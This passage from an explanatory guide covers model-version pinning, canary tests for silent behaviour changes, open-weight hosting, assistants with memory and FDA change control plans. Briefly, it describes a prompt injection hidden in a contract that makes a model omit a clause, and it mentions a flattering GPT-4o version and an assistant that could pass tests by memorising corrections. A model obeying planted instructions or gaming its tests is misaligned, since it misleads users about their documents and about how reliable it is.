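"Thinking" here means the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To get it back in August, Huang had to request maximum effort. The model then used thinking in every run, but wrote only about 80% as much as in June. Huang therefore treats the maximum-effort results as a new set-up, not a repeat of the old one.

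The changes were also selective. The influence of option order roughly halved, while the influence of the question's wording stayed the same to three decimal places. A test that measured only the influence of wording would have missed the change. The option-order result comes from just 11 matched groups of questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, although two larger comparisons found similar drops of 41% to 48%.

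These observations of behaviour don't establish the cause. Anthropic says that it never updates the weights or configuration of an existing model name. It also says that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic can produce "minor differences", and that such a change is the most likely explanation when a stable model starts behaving differently. In Huang's results, a stricter safety classifier could explain the refusals, and a new rule for when to think could explain the missing reasoning. But no outsider can inspect the weights, so the claim that they stayed the same rests on Anthropic's word. The prompts also differed slightly, because the command-line program added the current date and its own version number. A date seems unlikely to stop the model thinking altogether, but the study can't rule it out.

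Losing all thinking at low effort is hard to call a minor difference, and Huang found no notice of the change. But the study didn't measure whether the model's answers became less accurate, so the accountant can't use it to judge whether Sonnet 4.6 got worse at contracts.

Other pinned models barely changed. When Huang sent Claude Haiku 4.5 identical prompts four weeks apart, 97.5% of its answers were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated 98.8% of its answers after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved, which suggests random variation rather than a lasting change.

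The software between the user and the model can change as well. Huang intercepted what popular programming tools send along with a user's question. By default, Anthropic's tool added a hidden prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools, while OpenAI's Codex added an agent prompt of 21,335 characters. Someone who pins the model but lets such a tool update itself has pinned only part of the system. How much this matters depends on the model. The share of answers in a usable format differed between the command-line tools and direct requests by about 41 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 but only 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since Huang collected the two sets of answers at different times.

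### Canary tests

People are poor at noticing by feel that a model has changed, so it is better to check with a program. A canary test sends the same few requests every day and compares the answers with earlier ones. Unlike a regression set, which is much larger, it is meant to detect changes in a version already in use.

The accountant could write 20 questions with short answers that a program can compare exactly, such as the tax due on a given income or the date on which a sample contract ends. The accountant should run them through the same software as the real work. Some should be difficult. Huang found that irrelevant details in a question affected models' answers most when the models were almost evenly split between answers, and hardly at all when they strongly favored one. Questions that are very easy for a model may therefore not reveal a small change in it.

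The canary needs an alarm threshold that allows for random variation in the answers. Developers used to reduce this variation by lowering the temperature setting, and Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend always setting it explicitly. But Anthropic removed the setting from its newest API version in October 2026, and Google has deprecated it. Users therefore have to measure how often the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.

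Suppose the accountant runs the canary for two weeks, saves the most common answer to each question, and finds that 7 of the 280 answers differ from it. The normal mismatch rate, q, is then about 2.5%. If mismatches are independent, the chance of at least k among 20 answers on an ordinary day is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(20, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 20

For three mismatches this is 1.3%, or about one false alarm every 11 weeks. For four it is 0.14%, or about one in two years, so four is a sensible threshold. A second rule can catch smaller changes by flagging any week with nine or more mismatches among its 140 answers, which would also happen by chance only about once in two years.

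| Mismatch rate | Chance that the daily rule gives an alarm within a week | Chance that the weekly rule gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (no change) | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 11% | 27% |
| 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 20% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The right threshold depends on the model's normal mismatch rate. If that rate were 14.4%, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna's repeated answers differed, a threshold of four would cause a false alarm about every third day, so the accountant would need to set it at nine. A two-week baseline gives only a rough estimate of the normal rate, so it makes sense to recalculate the threshold after a month or two.

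Comparing answers alone could miss a change like the one in Sonnet 4.6, since a model may stop thinking and still get easy questions right. So the program should also record refusals, the length of each answer and the number of thinking tokens. If a model normally thinks in 59% of runs, the chance that it won't think in any of 20 independent runs is about one in 50 million, so a single day would have been enough to notice that change.

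Canaries are worse at finding faults that affect few requests. A fault like Anthropic's, at its initial rate of 0.8%, would affect one of the accountant's 20 questions about once every six days and would rarely cause an alarm. Such errors have to be caught by ordinary checks on real work.

After an alarm, the accountant should immediately rerun the canary and look for an announcement from the provider. If the mismatches persist, the accountant should run the regression set, because a canary can't show whether the change made the model better or worse. In the meantime, checking more of the model's work is safer. The accountant should also keep the questions and results outside the provider's platform. OpenAI told users in June 2026 that it would shut down its evaluation tool at the end of November.

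### The costs of staying put

A pinned model lacks the improvements in later versions, such as Opus 5.5's better depreciation schedules in the earlier example. To benefit from them, the accountant can keep the pinned version for work it already does well and try new versions on the rest.

Missed security fixes are a more serious problem. Someone could hide text in a contract telling the model to leave a clause out of its summary. If the developer trains later versions to resist this trick, the pinned version remains vulnerable. The provider can still add protection in the serving layer, such as a filter that looks for hidden instructions, which is one reason not to want a serving layer that never changes. People whose model reads documents from strangers or can act on its own face the greatest risk, so they have more reason to update early.

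Pinning also makes changes less frequent but larger. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic will have released about six newer versions by July 2027, when it may retire Opus 5. If accuracy typically shifts by 5 points at each release and the shifts are independent, moving across all six at once would typically shift it by 5 × √6, or about 12 points. The accountant's 260 old checks would then be only about as informative as six new ones. Real jumps may be smaller, since some of the changes Xu and Wu measured cancelled out over two updates.

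Even so, the accountant would know the model better for most of the year by pinning. Someone who always takes the latest Opus has a record worth 23 checks just after a release and 65 just before the next. A person who switches only once a year starts with a record worth about six checks and is behind until the next release, about two months later. After that, the pinned record stays ahead and reaches about 266 checks by the end of the year.

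The best time to move to a new version is before the provider forces the change. An accountant who switches in a quiet month can run both versions side by side and go back to the old one if necessary, while waiting for Anthropic's 60 days' notice may mean testing the new version during the busiest weeks of the tax year. Pinning does not help if the provider has to suspend the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

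### Keeping the weights oneself

Running an open-weight model on one's own computers is the strongest form of pinning. The user downloads the weights and can keep them for as long as the licence allows, and no provider can redirect requests to another model or change the hidden instructions. Unlike customers of Claude or GPT, the user can also confirm that the weights haven't changed by calculating a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if any part of the file changes.

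The user then becomes responsible for the serving layer. New software or a different graphics chip can change how the computer rounds numbers, which occasionally changes an answer, so the software version and settings are worth recording along with the checksum. A canary test is still useful after any update.

The main drawback of open-weight models is lower capability. The best are some months behind the best closed models, and the largest are too big for most small firms to run. Each weight usually takes two bytes to store, so Google's open 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model needs about 62 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. A model with 700 billion weights would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to about 350 gigabytes, but the compressed model can behave differently and needs its own tests.

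Being some months behind matters little for work that older models already did well, such as the accountant's client letters. It matters more for depreciation schedules if only the newest models can do them. Before buying any hardware, the accountant can run the regression set on an open model to see whether it can do the work.

A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company doesn't need their own hardware, but the model's behavior can still change without notice because the company controls the serving layer and may compress the weights. If the company withdraws the model, the customer can move to another host or run the same weights privately.

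An old model's information goes out of date, however the model is kept. A version that the accountant pins for three years will lack tax rates set after its training, so the accountant has to include the current rates in each request.

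## Models that keep learning or adapt to their users

An accountant who is tired of pasting this year's tax rates into every request might prefer an assistant that remembers them. Such an assistant changes with use, even if the model behind it is pinned to one version. Last month's checks were then run on an assistant with fewer memories than today's, and no release date marks when those checks went out of date.

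### Three ways a model can adapt

With stored memory, the assistant saves notes about the user, or searches old conversations, and adds whatever seems relevant to the next request. The model's weights stay the same, but its answers can differ. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer this. If the accountant mentions that one client writes off its vans in equal yearly amounts, the assistant may use that method in the client's next schedule without being asked. It may also wrongly apply the method to a client that uses a different one.

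Users can also personalise a model deliberately, with settings or adapters. A setting, such as a standing instruction to show all workings, is added to every request. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains for one user or organisation and adds to a model whose own weights don't change. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can train an adapter, and removing it restores the original model.

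Continual learning updates a model's weights while it is in use. The main danger is forgetting, where the model gets worse at old cases as it learns new ones. The 2026 examples come from factories, not chat assistants. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new feature that lets a commercial machine-vision product from MVTec Software adapt to changing production environments. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The data covered 25 product configurations, and the model had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production.

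Anthropic has promised never to update the weights behind an existing model name, which rules out continual learning for a pinned Claude model. Chat companies do learn from their users more slowly, by training later versions on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This changes the model for everyone at once instead of adapting it to one person.

The three mechanisms also differ in how easily a user can inspect and undo a change. The accountant can read and delete stored notes if the product shows them. Nobody can read an adapter this way, but its owner can remove it. A change to the model's own weights is hard to reverse unless someone has saved an earlier copy.

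### Why general evaluations lose value

Published evaluations usually test a model that has no saved information about its user. Once two users have given their assistants different notes and corrections, neither is using quite the system that the evaluators tested, and what one user finds may not apply to the other's assistant.

Personalisation reduces the value of a general score for ordinary accuracy less than one might expect, because the score in the earlier example was already worth at most nine of the accountant's own checks. If personalisation adds an independent difference of 5 percentage points to the 10 assumed there, the score is worth 0.09 / (0.10² + 0.05²), or about seven checks.

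The loss is more serious for rare failures, which published evaluations measure best. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 0.1% of tasks, but an unlucky combination of stored notes raises the rate to 10% for one user in 200. The average over all users rises only to 0.15%. Even a very large test that included every user's stored notes could miss the problem if it reported only the average.

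A test of a system that learns also describes only the day on which someone ran it. How much this matters depends on how fast accuracy drifts. Let c be the number of checks a user makes each day and q the variance that drift adds each day. If the daily changes are small and independent, and the user discounts old results as the shelf-life formula requires, the user's record settles at a value of about

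√(p(1 − p) × c / q)

fresh checks. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time drifts by a typical 5 points over 60 days, about as much as the accountant assumed for each new Opus. At five checks a week, the record is always worth about 39 checks. With separate releases, it swung between 23 and 65. Gradual learning is therefore no harder to follow than a series of releases if it changes accuracy by the same amount overall. If accuracy drifts by 5 points every week, however, the record is worth only about 13 checks, and the margin of error is about 16 points.

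With an assistant that learns a little every day, the accountant does lose the warning that a release provides. The release of Opus 5.5, for example, made it obvious when to run the regression set.

Testing the assistant is also awkward, because it can learn from the test. If the accountant corrects an answer to a test task, the assistant may store the correction and pass next time without having improved at anything else. The same could happen with the questions in a daily canary test. The assistant should therefore use its existing memories during a test but not save new ones. A temporary chat that ignores memories would test the general model instead of the accountant's version.

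### Could learning make a model more predictable?

Adaptation arguably makes a model easier to trust. Anthropic decides what changes in a new Opus, and the accountant has to find out afterwards. But when an assistant learns from the accountant's own corrections, the accountant knows what those corrections were and where to look for their effects. If the assistant stops making the same mistake with vans, the accountant can predict its work better than before, even though nobody else could.

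The evidence for this is indirect. Solomon and colleagues studied updates using a ball-collecting game. After each round of corrections, the agent chose from a small set of ready-made strategies the one that best matched all the player's corrections so far. For the 69 players whose agent switched automatically, performance improved in 74% of comparisons on the board where they had made the corrections, and in 65% when averaged over 18 boards. Corrections were more likely to help in the situation that prompted them than elsewhere, which suits someone who does the same narrow work every day. But even on the corrected board, about a quarter of the updates brought no improvement.

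Feuerriegel's results suggest that a system can learn new cases without getting worse at old ones. On the Bosch data, continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with a broad set of alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. But maintenance predictions have a clear right answer that arrives in time to learn from, unlike many of the questions people ask an assistant.

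Neither study measured whether users got better at predicting the system's next mistake. The case is strongest for memories that users can read and for repetitive work that they check. It is much weaker for changes to a model's weights, where correcting one kind of schedule could affect another that the user never thought to check.

### How giving feedback affects trust

Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a system has learned from them. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 153 people reviewed what they believed was an AI system that found faces in photographs. The researchers had prepared its answers in advance. Each person saw three rounds of 30 photographs, and the system made 18 mistakes in total. Depending on the group, its accuracy rose from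 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

About half the participants only said whether each answer was right. The others also corrected mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes around faces. The researchers told these participants that the system would learn from their corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly learned.

People who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, whether its real accuracy rose, held steady or fell. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust that other factors in the experiment left unexplained. Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that the work of fixing mistakes made them easier to remember. But only the people who made corrections had been told that the system was learning, which may also have affected their trust.

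In a follow-up published in July 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan separated these explanations with three experiments in which the system never learned and its accuracy stayed at 80%. The first reused the photographs and independently varied whether people made corrections and whether they believed the system was learning. The other two used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions and rated the words it listed, and some also chose better words.

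| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of giving more feedback | How accuracy seemed to change over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 online workers | Finding faces | People thought the system had changed more for the worse | Fell |
| 2 | 144 online workers | Classifying passages | None found | Rose |
| 3 | 94 computer science students | Classifying passages, in varied order | None found | Rose |

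Believing the system was learning made no measurable difference in Experiment 1. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when answers were objectively right or wrong, but neither effect was statistically significant in this experiment. Only the effect on perceived change was significant, and just barely. Experiment 1 also isn't an independent replication, because the researchers reused two of its four groups from 2020. The evidence that correcting a model makes people distrust it is therefore weaker than it looked in 2020.

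The last column of the table matters more to someone judging an assistant that does learn. People thought an unchanging system was getting worse at finding faces and better at classifying passages. Even participants who had no reason to think the program was being updated thought its classifications improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that face-finding errors were glaring, while people gradually came to accept the program's reasons for its classifications. But they didn't vary how subjective a single task was, so some other difference between the tasks may be responsible.

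An accountant who feels that the assistant is "getting to know the clients" could be in the same position as those participants. A dated record of right and wrong answers would show whether the assistant had improved or the accountant had just got used to its habits.

How well people judge a change depends on which comparison they see. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, some players watched the old and new strategies on the board they had just corrected. When the new strategy was better on that board, they chose it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for players who watched a board chosen to bring out the differences. Players who saw the corrected board also felt more strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent. But as the earlier figures on rejecting bad updates showed, they were much worse at noticing when the new strategy was worse overall.

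An accountant can make a similar comparison by giving the assistant 50 old tasks twice, once with memory and once without, and reading only the pairs of answers that differ. Like comparing two versions of a model, this misses mistakes that both answers share, but it may reveal effects of memory in areas where the accountant made no corrections.

### Limits, retests and saved copies

When there is no stable version to test, a user can limit how much the system can change between tests, for example by restricting what it can learn. The accountant might let the assistant remember clients' preferences for letters but not tax rules, and then check mainly for changes in the letters.

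Another way is to retest after a set amount of change instead of after a set time. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each new memory typically shifts accuracy on some kind of work by half a percentage point, up or down, and that the shifts are independent. After 25 memories, accuracy will typically have moved by 0.5 × √25, or 2.5 points, and after 100 by 5 points. Someone who will tolerate only half as much drift has to test four times as often. One bad memory could do more harm than 50 ordinary ones, so any memory about a high-stakes task deserves its own test.

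A retest is most useful if the user can go back to an earlier state when it fails. Solomon and colleagues' experiment suggests how much being able to refuse a change can help. Players who saw the most revealing comparisons and could reject updates ended with agents that scored 9.77 on average over the 18 boards, compared with 8.11 for players whose agents updated automatically with no comparison shown. Reliance also followed quality in the group with the most revealing comparisons, where players who let the agent play a final game for a cash bonus had better agents than those who chose to play themselves. The researchers found no such difference in the other groups.

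Random checks on real work still matter between retests, because a new memory may affect a client whose work isn't in the test set.

### The FDA's change control plans

Regulators of medical devices have already had to decide how to approve a product that will change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes to market.

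The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition explains these parts in detail. The table pairs each part with what the accountant could do for an assistant with memory.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer should include | The accountant's equivalent |
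|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they affect every device or only some | Memory may hold clients' preferences and accounting methods, but not tax rates |
| Protocol: data | How to collect new data and keep test cases out of training | Test tasks that the assistant never gets to remember |
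| Protocol: retraining | What will change and what triggers it, such as a set quantity of new data or signs of drift | A retest after every 25 new memories and every change of version |
| Protocol: performance | Pass marks fixed in advance, and comparisons with the original and the latest version | The same tasks with no memories, with the last saved memories and with the current ones |
| Protocol: updates | How users will hear of changes, how the manufacturer will monitor them, and any plan for going back | A dated copy of the memories, to restore if filings get worse |
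| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | A check on whether one client's rule could affect another client |

If a change doesn't meet its pass mark and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and not make the change. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell.

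One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. It can release the new version and update the labelling if false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies detected stays within a fixed margin of the original's. In a second scenario, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no tests for it.

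The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a plan allowed each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could reduce accuracy from 90% to 80% without failing any comparison. A rule that accuracy must also stay within two points of the original would stop the third such update. The same applies to an assistant's memory, where each new note may look harmless beside the previous one.

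### What would not carry over to an assistant

A change control plan works because a medical device has a stated purpose. The FDA requires changes to stay within the device's intended use and advises manufacturers to list only a limited number of changes they can test. Nobody can list everything people do with a general-purpose assistant, so no plan could set a pass mark for all of it. A plan could cover one job, such as summarising contracts, and treat everything else as untested.

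One person also can't do enough testing. Suppose a device detects 90% of emergencies, and the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update's detection rate is no more than 5 percentage points lower. By the earlier formula for comparing versions, this takes about 565 emergencies for each version, or fewer if both are tested on the same ones. A manufacturer can do this once for thousands of hospitals. The accountant, at five checks a week, would need more than two years to make 565 checks, and the results would apply only to the accountant's own assistant.

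Even for medical devices, the FDA is cautious about automatic updates and adaptation to individual hospitals or patients, the changes most like those in a personal assistant. It describes automatic updates as an evolving area with added complexity, suggests limiting how far they can go, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying for authorization. If a device will adapt differently to each hospital or patient, the manufacturer's plan should explain which local conditions justify it.

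The accountant also has no equivalent of the FDA, which reviews the plan before the device changes and can act against a manufacturer that ignores it. An assistant's memory doesn't come with the labelling that the FDA recommends for devices, which would describe each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers manufacturers' quality systems, their internal procedures for controlling and recording changes. An accountant can keep dated copies of an assistant's memories, but that is only a modest version of a quality system.

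For tax filings, it is therefore simpler to keep memory off, use a pinned version and continue pasting in the rates. Memory makes more sense for client letters, where the accountant can quickly see whether the assistant has remembered a client's preferences correctly and a mistake does little harm.
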